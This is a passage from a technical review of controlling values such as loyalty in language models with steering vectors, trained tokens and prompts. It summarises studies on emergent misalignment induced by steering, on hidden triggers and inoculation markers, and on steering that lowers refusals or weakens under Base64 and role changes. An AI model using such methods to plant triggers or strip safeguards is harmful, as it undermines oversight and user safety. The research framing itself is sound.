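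Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. The two studies used different vectors and layers, and one counted unsafe answers under attack while the other had a judge score refusals over a mixed set of prompts. The link may therefore hold only in some settings, so low overlap with the refusal direction is not evidence that a loyalty vector is safe.

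*SteeringSafety* looks at a wider range of behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used 18 datasets to measure nine aspects of safety, ranging from refusal and bias to moral judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured everything else. Their summary of the unintended changes is

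entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all other datasets)

On average across the methods, reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Social behaviour (which includes sycophancy and trying to keep the user talking) and judgements about morality and politics changed by more than 10% in Llama and by about 5% in the other two models. In individual cases, scores fell by up to 76% on social behaviour and 26% on commonsense morality.

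The reasoning tests did not include MMLU, but their results suggest that a similar benchmark could miss most of these changes, and so could an overall average like SteerScope's.

Some side effects had no obvious connection with the target. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, by up to 28 points. These opposite shifts are easier to explain by differences in the models' representations. A link in meaning between hallucination and politics, or contrastive data that mixed the two, should have moved both models the same way. Siu and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause but say their measurements can't establish it. The chosen layer and coefficient could also differ between models.

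The standard procedure discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Leaving out this check often more than doubled the entanglement in the experiments on refusal and hallucination. A gate similar to ConVA's also reduced entanglement in most cases. But even with the gate, one kind of steering against hallucination made Llama more likely to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgements.

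### Misalignment from a narrow source

What a steering vector is derived from can matter as much as what it is meant to change. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became hostile or harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that a steering vector can produce much of this effect without changing a model's weights.

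Across six models and two sets of harmful requests, the unsteered models gave coherent, harmful answers at most 4% of the time. The fine-tuned models did so in 1% to 33% of cases, and the steered models in 11% to 62%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so steering alone does not explain the increase.

These figures probably reflect lost refusals more than changed values. Both of Cao and colleagues' tests use direct requests for harm, and Betley and colleagues stress that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions. Even so, an operator who takes a loyalty vector from a fine-tuned model would have to check what else the fine-tuning had changed.

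### Whether a code contains what it was trained on

Leaving out a trained-in code doesn't restore the original model, so behaviour learned with the code could also appear without it. For instance, Guo and colleagues' model learned to be less honest when the code specified low honesty, and an operator would want to know whether any of that dishonesty appears when the code is absent.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran experiments that bear on this question. Their method puts an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" in front of training examples that show an unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is in use. The instruction is plain language, but it works as a trained-in code because the weights are trained with it. Some of their experiments used a meaningless marker instead:

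| Training examples with the code | Code | Other training examples | Behaviour without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in Spanish | Instruction to speak Spanish | Answers in French | French |
| Insecure programs | Meaningless marker | Secure programs | Aligned |
| Insecure programs | Instruction to be evil | None | Far less misaligned |
| Insecure programs | Meaningless marker | None | Misaligned |

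The marker confined the misalignment to prompts containing it only when the training data also included secure programs without the marker. A marker that appears on every example doesn't help the model predict which kind of program comes next, so training doesn't teach the model to make its behaviour depend on the marker. The instruction worked even without these contrasting examples, so its wording mattered.

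Tan and colleagues explain this in terms of surprise. Suppose the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary question and 0.95 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The loss on that word, −ln p, is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Because the loss is already so low with the instruction, training barely pushes the model towards Spanish in general.

If this account is right, an instruction that brings out the trait before training should contain it better. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found this pattern and recommends testing candidate instructions on the model before training it. But a suitable instruction isn't always available. In the emergent misalignment experiments of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the original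 model refused to follow them.

There is also evidence that containment is incomplete. The models trained with the instruction to be evil still wrote insecure programs without it, so the instruction had contained their general hostility but not the narrower habit of writing insecure code. Other prompts could also bring the hostility back. In some models, "You write insecure code" did so, although it had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for hostility. The absence of leakage under a neutral prompt is therefore only weak evidence that other prompts won't cause it.

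A code can also fail to work when it should. Tan and colleagues trained a model on the mixture of marked insecure programs and unmarked secure ones, but gave every example a system prompt saying that an unusual token would make the assistant malicious. When they removed this prompt after training, the marker had lost most of its effect. This method is a useful defence against hidden triggers, but it could also make a loyalty code unreliable if the code's training data always included a system prompt explaining it.

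None of these experiments used codes that set a value to one of several levels. A new "loyalty 1" token would start out as meaningless as the marker, so the developer should include plenty of ordinary advice without a code in the training data. The developer should then test the model without the code, on neutral prompts and on prompts that mention friendship or betrayal.

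## Combining several value controls

The operator asks for more loyalty and less fairness, so two controls may have to work on the same answer. A control that works well alone can still fail when the other is active, because the other changes the activations and attention it acts on.

### Compatible requests and conflicting values

When requests are compatible, such as answering in Spanish and keeping to 50 words, an experimenter can count an answer as a success only if it meets all of them. This is stricter than scoring each request separately. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on workplace scenarios that each involved several company values. With no control, the models complied with 87% to 88% of the values, but they complied with every relevant value in only 61% to 64% of the scenarios. If three values each had an independent 87% chance of success, all three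 would succeed only 66% of the time.

Other requests combine values that conflict. If the operator asked for more loyalty and more fairness, no advice about the friend's theft could satisfy both fully. The chatbot could suggest that the user press the friend to confess, which partly serves each value. The score should therefore measure whether the answer ranks or weights the values as the operator requested, because counting only answers that fully satisfy both would make every answer a failure.

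Advice to stand by the friend satisfies both parts of "more loyalty, less fairness", so the combination is not a conflict in this sense. The difficulty is that the two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so a control for one may also move the other.

Values seem to conflict fairly often when people ask for advice. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. The model labeled 92 as requests for personal advice, and 23 of those involved central values from different parts of the value circle.

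### Adding two vectors

Let v₁ and v₂ be steering vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of c. If the software adds both with the coefficient α, the activation's component along v₁ changes by

(αv₁ + αv₂) · v₁ = α(1 + c)

The change is 1.4α when c = 0.4, which is 40% more than v₁ would cause alone, and 0.6α when c = −0.4. The component along v₂ changes by the same amount in each case.

The operator wants to add a loyalty vector and subtract a fairness vector, which reverses the effect of the overlap. The component along loyalty then rises by α(1 − c), and the component along fairness falls by the same amount:

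| Cosine similarity c | Change along each vector when adding both | Change along loyalty when subtracting fairness | α needed for changes of +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6α | 1.4α | 0.71 |
| 0 | α | α | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.4α | 0.6α | 1.67 |
| 0.94 | 1.94α | 0.06α | 16.7 |

A developer who knows c can correct for it. To change the two components by t₁ and t₂, the coefficients α₁ and α₂ must satisfy

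α₁ + cα₂ = t₁

cα₁ + α₂ = t₂

The correction becomes impractical when the vectors are nearly parallel. At c = 0.94, the software would add one large vector and subtract a nearly identical one, leaving only the small difference between them. Any noise in that difference would grow with the coefficients. The combined step would also be about four times as long as at c = 0, making damage to the text more likely.

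These equations describe a single layer. Later layers transform the activation nonlinearly, so a larger component along the loyalty vector doesn't guarantee more loyal advice.

Conditioning tokens interfere differently, by competing for attention. If one token takes half of a head's attention, adding a second token with the same weight would reduce the first one's share to a third. The order of tokens also matters, because a later token can attend to an earlier one but not the reverse, whereas steering vectors added at the same layer have the same sum in any order.

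### A learned "and"

Radevski and colleagues tried to train a general way of combining their tokens, which are input embeddings learned while the model stays frozen. The 15 behaviours the tokens were meant to control were languages, word-count ranges, sentence counts and capitalisation styles.

In the first stage, Radevski and colleagues trained one token for each behaviour to reproduce the effect of a written instruction. They used self-distillation, in which the same model is both the teacher, which receives the instruction, and the student, which receives the token. Each behaviour had 50,000 example questions, and its instruction was worded in ten ways so that the token would not depend on one phrasing. They also flattened the teacher's and student's probabilities during training, which made the student match the teacher's whole distribution and not just its most likely word.

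In the second stage, they froze the behaviour tokens and trained a single new embedding, the "and" token. The teacher now received two instructions, such as to answer in Spanish and to use 10 to 50 words. The student received the question followed by the Spanish token, the "and" token and the length token. Only the "and" embedding could change, so it had to work for many pairs of instructions.

The loss for this stage was

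L = L_match + λ Σ_b cos²(e_and, e_b)

L_match measures the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, and e_b is the embedding of behaviour b. The second term, the orthogonality loss, penalises any similarity between the "and" token and a behaviour token, so that "and" doesn't turn into another request for Spanish. Radevski and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and started the "and" embedding at zero.

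The second stage left out four behaviours: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. An "unseen" combination contains at least one of these. Each of the four had its own trained token, but none appeared in the pairs used to train the "and" token. That training used only pairs, so it included no combinations of three behaviours either.

The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-8B that satisfied every constraint, averaged over all orders of the tokens or instructions:

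| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Prompt | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Tokens with the learned "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
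| Tokens with the learned "and", plus prompt | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

On unseen pairs, the learned "and" was almost 15 points more accurate than placing the tokens side by side, and more than 10 points more accurate than the ordinary word "and". On unseen triples, it beat side-by-side tokens by 26 points. This is good evidence that the embedding learned something general about combining instructions. Prompts did about as well as the learned "and" on seen combinations but 5 points worse on unseen ones.

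### How far the token result extends

The tokens' lead over prompts on unseen pairs was largest on Qwen3-8B. It was 3.0 points on Qwen3-14B and 2.6 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. On four other models the two methods were within a point of each other, and on Gemma 3 the tokens were 2.5 points behind. Overall, these results suggest that the tokens combined about as well as prompts, and sometimes better.

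The tokens were more sensitive to order when there were more of them. Radevski and colleagues took the largest difference in accuracy between any two orders of a combination and averaged it over the combinations. They give two sets of figures for Qwen3-8B:

| Where the figures appear | Pairs: prompt | Pairs: tokens | Triples: prompt | Triples: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of methods | 7.8 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
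| Comparison of model families | 5.1 | 4.1 | 15.1 | 21.2 |

The exact numbers differ, but in both sets order affects the tokens less than the prompts when two are combined, and more when three are combined. In a test with four behaviours on Qwen3-14B, the difference between orders reached 60 points for the tokens and 19.5 for the prompts. Average accuracy was 53.5% for the tokens and 64.4% for the prompts, so the prompts now had the advantage. An operator could test every order and keep the best, but four tokens already have 24 possible orders.

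The orthogonality loss may also matter less than its inclusion in the main design suggests. It added only about 2 points to accuracy on unseen pairs when the "and" embedding started from zero, as in the main experiments. The gain was larger, from 55.2% to 70.8% on Qwen3-4B, when the embedding started as a copy of the ordinary word's embedding. In a separate test with the loss weight λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, accuracy was 67.6%, 65.0%, 69.1% and 63.9%. These differences look more like variation between training runs than a steady benefit from the loss.

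The 0.5% result for contrastive activation addition needs the most caution. The judge model rated the quality of these outputs at 1.1 out of 5 on average, and Radevski and colleagues describe them as broken. They built the vectors at layer 10 and added them there with a coefficient of 3, which they chose by testing single behaviours. For combinations, they added the vectors and kept the coefficient of 3 for each. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length sum to a step 41% longer than one alone, and three sum to a step 73% longer. A coefficient near the largest that works for one vector can therefore be far too large for two.

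The tasks also suit the tokens. A constant steering vector can make an answer shorter, but it can't easily keep it between 70 and 90 words. Each token learned to reproduce the effect of a written instruction that the model could already follow. So the 76-point gap shows that this way of adding vectors failed on these tasks, but not how two well-tuned value vectors would compare with two value tokens.

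Values are also more likely to conflict than tasks such as answering in Spanish and staying within 50 words. Even if a token for loyalty and one for fairness each reproduced the effect of its instruction perfectly, the "and" token would have to learn how much of one value to give up for the other. It would be trained to match the frozen model's own response to the two instructions, so it would learn whatever balance the model already strikes. Guo and colleagues' preference tokens come closer to addressing this problem because their second training stage gives each quality an explicit weight, but using them requires changing the model's parameters.

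### Gates that learn to work together

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) got much better results with vectors in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They combined each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviour directions, such as funny, serious, formal or truthful, on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The score was a harmonic mean that combined success on the language and the behaviour with relevance to the question.

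Ordinary vectors with constant strengths scored 49.6 out of 100 on these pairs, compared with 72.4 for prompts. These scores use a different scale from the percentages above, and the vectors acted at every layer instead of one. Even so, simply adding vectors does not always fail completely.

Gurgurov and colleagues then replaced each constant with a gate, a small function that calculates the strength from the current activation h:

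α = w · h + b

Each attribute has its own gate at every layer, with learned weights w and a learned constant b. Training adjusts the gates to make example answers with the desired attribute more likely, while the steering directions and the language model stay fixed. ConVA's gate instead turns steering on or off according to the question.

Gates trained separately can still interfere with each other. In a hypothetical example, the activation starts with a component of 0 along two directions, and each gate applies a strength of 2 to raise its own component to 2. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, each component ends up at 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8. Two gates trained together could learn to apply a strength of 1.43 instead, which would bring each component to 1.43 × 1.4, or about 2.

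The results fit this account:

| Control | Average score on pairs |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.4 |
| Vectors with constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| First gate fixed, second trained with it active | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The jointly trained gates also damaged general knowledge less than constant vectors did. On four tests with two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with a pair of joint gates and 41.6% with a pair of constant vectors. With three attributes, average accuracy was 61.2% with joint gates and 39.2% with constant vectors.

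This method needs new training for each combination, and ten values make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Radevski and colleagues instead trained one "and" token for all their combinations. The comparison with prompts is also uneven, because the gates were trained on example answers that showed both attributes, while the prompts had no training. Gurgurov and colleagues did not test trained tokens or conflicting values. A joint gate for loyalty and fairness would need example answers that balance the two as the operator wants, so someone would have to decide on that balance.

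### Isolating one value among many

Mittal and colleagues address a problem that arises earlier, when the developer collects the contrastive pairs. They used a list of 21 company values, including innovation, confidentiality and accountability. A workplace scenario usually involves several of them, so the obvious pair contrasts an answer that follows all the relevant values with one that violates them all.

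Vectors built this way for different values were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 on Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini and 0.91 on Mistral-7B. Each vector mostly captured the difference between complying and not complying, and the same pair of answers could contribute to several vectors. At a similarity of 0.94, raising one value while lowering another would need the very large coefficients in the earlier table.

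The VIAS method changes the pairs:

1. Ask the model to respond to a scenario with a prompt that lists all the relevant values.
2. Ask again with one value missing from the list.
3. Keep the pair only if a judge model finds that the first answer complies with that value and the second doesn't.
4. Check that both answers comply with at least half of the other values.
5. Average the difference in activations over the pairs that remain.

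Only 384 to 803 of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model passed these checks. The average absolute cosine similarity fell to about 0.1 on Qwen and Mistral but was still 0.45 on Phi.

Mittal and colleagues then used 800 test scenarios to measure how often an answer complied with every relevant value. The input control was a prompt that listed those values.

| Control | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
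|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| VIAS vector | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| VIAS vector and prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The combination of prompting and steering scored highest on every model, but the gains over the prompt alone on Qwen and Mistral could be due to chance (p = 0.108 and 0.054). The gain on Phi was much larger, though Mittal and colleagues found it when steering at one layer and not at another. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because two people who labelled a sample of the answers agreed only weakly. The judge model agreed with each of them somewhat more than they did with each other.

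These results provide less evidence about combining individual values than the method's name suggests, because the VIAS vector in the table is an average over all retained pairs and the software adds the same vector in every scenario. When Mittal and colleagues combined only the vectors for the values relevant to each scenario, compliance without a prompt was 60.2%, 65.9% and 61.6%, so selecting the relevant values brought no improvement.

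Mittal and colleagues also tested whether steering towards one value changed it more than the others. They divided the average change in the target value by the average size of the change in the other values, so a control that isolated its target would have a ratio well above 1. The ratios were −0.53 on Qwen, −0.14 on Mistral and 0.45 on Phi, so the target value fell on average in the first two models. Making the vectors less similar is therefore not enough to give the operator separate controls for loyalty and fairness.

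### Two values chosen for each person

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested combinations on dilemmas in which the values conflict. They wanted advice to reflect the priorities of the person asking, as measured by a standard questionnaire for Schwartz's values. From 959 people in the United States, they selected 152 value profiles that differed as much as possible. They also generated 1,501 dilemmas, each setting two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other.

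For each dilemma, a language model rates how relevant each of 19 values is. The software multiplies this rating by the importance of the value to the user:

s = u × r

Here u is the user's score for the value relative to their own average, and r is 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest s become the targets. In a dilemma about a friend's theft, a user might score 1.2 for dependability, 0.4 for concern for everyone's welfare, and −0.8 for achievement. If r is 1 for the first two and 0.5 for the third, s is 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, so the targets are dependability and concern for everyone's welfare.

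The prompt asks the model to prioritize these values and also names up to two relevant values that matter less to the user. For steering, Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a vector for each value from about 137 contrastive pairs and added the two target vectors over overlapping ranges of layers. They stopped at two because adding more tended to weaken each vector's effect and make the text less coherent.

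A judge model scored each answer on the 19 values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. A correlation of 1 means the answer ranked those values in the same order as the user. A second judge rated how well the answer's reasoning supported its recommendation, from 1 to 5.

| Control | Llama-3.1-8B: correlation | Llama-3.1-8B: logic | Qwen3-8B: correlation | Qwen3-8B: logic |
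|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Prompt with the whole profile | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Vectors for selected values | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| Vectors and prompt for selected values | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |

On Llama, the vectors nearly matched the prompt, and the two together did clearly better than either alone. But logical quality fell to 3.16, from 3.46 with vectors alone and 3.81 with the prompt alone. In one published example of this, a user is torn between a six-month artistic residency and helping family and neighbours at home. With both controls, the chatbot recommends the residency but also warns that going might mean missing the chance to create something important, which is a reason to go.

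The model's answers matched the profile better and had stronger reasoning when it was given only selected values than when the prompt listed all 19. An operator who combines controls may therefore get better results by choosing a few values for each question than by keeping all the controls on.

The prompt and the vectors scored close to each other partly because the prompt also named the values that mattered less to the user. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed those values, the prompt's correlation on a smaller set of answers fell from 0.36 to 0.30. The vectors had no direct equivalent, since the software added vectors for the target values and subtracted none. Subtracting a vector for the less important value might help, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't test this. The limit of two vectors might also hurt when the two target values oppose each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that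 such vectors could partly cancel, as in the example with a cosine similarity of −0.4.

The controls worked better for some users than for others. With both controls on Llama, the correlation averaged 0.54 for people whose highest value was caring and 0.34 for those whose highest value was dominance. Without controls, the averages were 0.20 and −0.04. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model's training favours cautious and helpful advice, which makes selfish priorities harder to express.

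Human ratings suggest that readers may notice only modest changes. On a six-point scale, 51 people rated the target values 4.62 in answers with the prompt and 4.44 in answers with no control. Their ratings of the other values hardly changed. People did not rate the steered answers in this study, so the evidence for those comes only from judge models. Readers in a second study rated logic more leniently than the judge did, especially for a fine-tuned version of the model, so the judge's scores may also overstate the loss in quality.

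### Using input controls and vectors together

Combining steering with an input control is most worthwhile when the input control alone leaves room for improvement. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the effects of context and steering add in log odds. If a prompt brings the probability of loyal advice to 0.50, a vector that adds 1 to the log odds raises it to 0.73. If the prompt already brings it to 0.95, the same vector raises it only to 0.98 and could still damage the text.

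The results on Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. The prompt with selected values already reached a correlation of 0.541. Adding the vectors raised it only to 0.543 and lowered logical quality by three quarters of a point. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned the vectors less thoroughly for this model, so better settings might reduce the drop in quality, but with the current settings an operator would have no reason to add the vectors. On Llama, where the prompt had less effect, adding vectors raised the correlation by 0.11.

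Two input controls can also complement each other. When Radevski and colleagues added written instructions to their tokens, all eight models were more accurate on unseen combinations than with instructions alone. The largest gain, from 40.2% to 52.9%, was for an 8-billion-parameter Llama on combinations of three, even though the tokens alone had done slightly worse than the instructions. In most of these tests, using both was also less sensitive to order than using tokens alone, and response quality on Qwen3-8B stayed at 4.9 out of 5. There is no comparable result for value tokens, but the approach is easy to try because it adds only a sentence to the input.

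A developer who combines controls has to tune them together. For Mittal and colleagues' vector on Qwen, the best coefficient was 4 without a prompt and 24 with one, so a coefficient tuned for the vector alone would have been far too small for the combination. The coefficient that Radevski and colleagues chose for single vectors may have been too large for several vectors at once. Developers should test the model's reasoning as well as its values when tuning, because using vectors along with the prompt on Llama improved the match with users' profiles but weakened the logic.

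None of these studies combines a trained value token with a steering vector. Their effects could add up, as those of prompts and vectors often do. But if a token that names a level, such as "loyalty 3", already produces the requested amount, adding a loyalty vector will push the answer past it. The operator would do better to use the vector to correct something the token leaves wrong, such as fairness that rises along with loyalty, and to choose the vector's coefficient with the token already in the input.

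## Robustness to new inputs, long conversations and hostile users

A developer might tune a loyalty control on a few hundred test questions, but users may then phrase things differently, raise other topics, have long conversations, or try to disable the control. A control can work in some of these cases and fail in others, so each needs its own test. Most of the evidence on new inputs concerns steering vectors. The most thorough tests with hostile users concern a model whose control was part of its pretraining.

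### Steering that works backwards

Even on questions like those it came from, a steering vector can push individual answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used contrastive activation addition on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality, politics, ethics and potentially dangerous behaviour. Each vector came from 250 questions, and they tested it on 500 others. For each test question they calculated

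m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability, so m is the log odds between the two answers. Steering raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

A fall in m can be too small to matter, so these figures don't mean that a third of the answers changed for the worse. If m falls from 2 to 1.8, for example, the probability of the desired answer only falls from 0.88 to 0.86. The baseline for these figures is about 50%, because a vector that only added noise would lower m about half the time.

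The format of the training questions had little effect on steering, much less than the choice of behaviour did. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. All seven raised m on average and none was clearly best, although vectors trained on the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

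Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is how closely the difference within each contrastive pair matches the steering vector in direction, where the steering vector is the average of those differences. For example, differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes neither pair well.

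The other property is how well the two kinds of activation separate along the vector:

d′ = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / standard deviation

If both groups follow a normal distribution, about 2% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, and 31% does when d′ is 1. Behaviours with better agreement or separation showed larger effects and fewer reversals. Agreement and separation are correlated, so low values of both are closer to one warning sign than two.

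The operator can calculate both before steering. Poor agreement among the loyalty pairs might mean that they mix different kinds of loyalty, such as to a friend and to a firm. Braun and colleagues tested one model on multiple-choice questions, with no input control, so their results don't show how often a trained token would backfire.

### One setting for changed conditions

In practice, an operator chooses a coefficient once and leaves it alone. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods this way, on six models and eight behaviours. They set each coefficient on calibration data and then changed the input. The changes included giving the model a role, rewriting the template around the question, and encoding the text in Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer with contrastive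 activation addition. Retention is the lowest probability under any of these changes, divided by the steered probability on ordinary inputs.

| Model | No steering | Steered | Steered, new role | Steered, new template | Steered, Base64 | Lowest retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
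| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

New roles and templates had small and mixed effects on refusal. They did more to weaken steering towards hallucination in the smaller Llama, where a new role lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.67. The unsteered model's probability on ordinary inputs was 0.59.

Base64 brought every model to about 0.5, the result expected from guessing between two answers. Ding and colleagues treat this as a failure of steering, but models of this size may be unable to read Base64. Retention doesn't show which explanation is right because it leaves out how the unsteered model responds to Base64.

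Retention also favours weak steering. Gemma was the only model in the table to pass the benchmark's robustness test, and it passed because its probability started lower. Under Base64, its probability was as low as any other model's. On refusal, all four of these models had already failed the benchmark's test of control on ordinary inputs under both steering methods. That test requires a high score, a clear improvement and low variance. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that steering at a fixed strength is often weak than that rewording a question destroys its effect.

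### Topics missing from the training texts

A vector can also fail on new topics because its training texts covered too few. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built a vector for each of ten concepts by taking the concept's average activation and subtracting the average across all concepts. When about 90% of the examples came from a single topic, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic. The steering score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.57 to 0.31.

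Their own method, CCS, removes directions in which the other concepts vary as much as the target does. For each direction, it calculates

(average squared distance of the target's activations from the common centre) − r × (the same average for the other concepts)

and keeps the k directions with the largest values. Suppose that loyal texts have averages of 5 along a loyalty direction and 2 along a topic direction, while texts about other values have 1 and 4. With r = 1, the results are 4 and −2, so keeping one direction turns a vector of (2, 1) into (2, 0). On the skewed data, CCS scored 0.54, or 88% of its score on balanced data, without any labels for topic. It needs texts about other concepts for comparison, and five to ten concepts gave most of the benefit.

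Vectors can also work in situations very different from their training texts. An honesty vector derived from 50 scenarios about admitting a mistake, applied with Herbster and colleagues' selective rules, raised scores on a separate honesty benchmark and reduced deception in a hidden-role game. It also doubled how often an auditor discovered behaviours that other models had learned to hide.

When the language changes, a steering vector can still affect the concept while damaging the text, as the difference-of-means vector did in SteerScope. None of these tests included a trained token.

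### Twenty turns of conversation

By the dilution formula, a vector added at every token should outlast a control placed once at the start of a conversation. Xenos and colleagues compared the two over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B and five concepts. After the first question, the user sent a fixed series of follow-ups that made sense only in the light of the earlier replies. The input control was a prompt, in the form of a system prompt that asked for the concept. The table gives the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept:

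| Control | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| CCS vector | 93% | 80% |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations in several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

Prompted replies stayed fluent but drifted from the concept. With CCS, the share of replies on the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the loss was in fluency. With contrastive activation addition, the replies became repetitive. The steering probably accumulates, because the model attends to its own earlier steered replies while the software keeps adding the vector.

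Five concepts on one model are too few to show that a good vector's effect lasts longer than a prompt's. Repeating the prompt at every turn might also prevent much of the drift. In a long conversation, the operator should test whether a prompt still has its effect and whether steered text is still readable. In the multi-turn tests by Herbster and colleagues, honesty and compassion also held up while the text became more repetitive.

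A steering vector whose effect lasts is still limited in the information it can store. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) considers storing the effect of one conversation as a change in activations and replaying it in a later one. While the original words are in the context, attention recomputes their effect for each question. The stored change is a fixed average of those effects, so it preserves only what is the same for every later question. A loyalty vector could preserve a general tendency to favour friends, but not an exception for cases where someone might get hurt.

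Neither experiment on long conversations included a trained token. A single token at the start of the input might gradually lose its effect, as a prompt does, but software could reinsert it at each turn.

### Mancelle-3B's control channel

Castillo and colleagues prepared Mancelle-3B's pretraining data as follows:

1. Cut web pages into segments of about 256 tokens, and use a sparse autoencoder on another model, Gemma 3 4B, to find which features are active in each segment.
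2. Group 7,208 of the clearer features into 844 units, each with a description in words.
3. For each segment, mark up to 48 strongly active units as positive and up to 48 others as negative, and leave out the rest.

During training, a separate encoder processes the marks, and the language model attends to the encoder's output while predicting the segment. Each position attends only to the output for its own segment's marks, and the encoder receives no information from the text.

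The marks describe text that the model has yet to predict, so using them lowers the training loss. The most it can gain per segment is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

Here C is the earlier text, Y is the next segment, F is the set of marks, and H measures uncertainty. To increase this gain, Castillo and colleagues cut the pages at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. The earlier text then helps little in predicting what follows, so the model has to rely on the marks. In a smaller version of the model, with about 400 million parameters, this splicing made steering 12% stronger at the highest setting.

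The model was pretrained for nearly ten epochs on 54 billion tokens of educational web text. Castillo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1.25 million conversations. In 29% of them, GPT-4.1-mini had written the reply around a concept unrelated to the question.

In use, the model predicts the units for its next segment. The software steers it by mixing this prediction with a vector over the 844 units, at a strength set by a continuous factor. The vector can come from 144 example texts or from a one-sentence description. Mancelle's conditions are therefore discrete in training, where each unit is positive, negative or absent, and continuous in use. Its results concern the choice between a control that the model learns during pretraining through a dedicated channel and one that a developer adds to a finished model. They can't show that discrete tokens are more robust than continuous vectors.

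A continuous factor didn't give fine control either. Raising it from 0 to 2 hardly changed how strongly the concept appeared (from 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2), and most of the effect came between factors of 4 and 6.

### Strength and fluency without an attack

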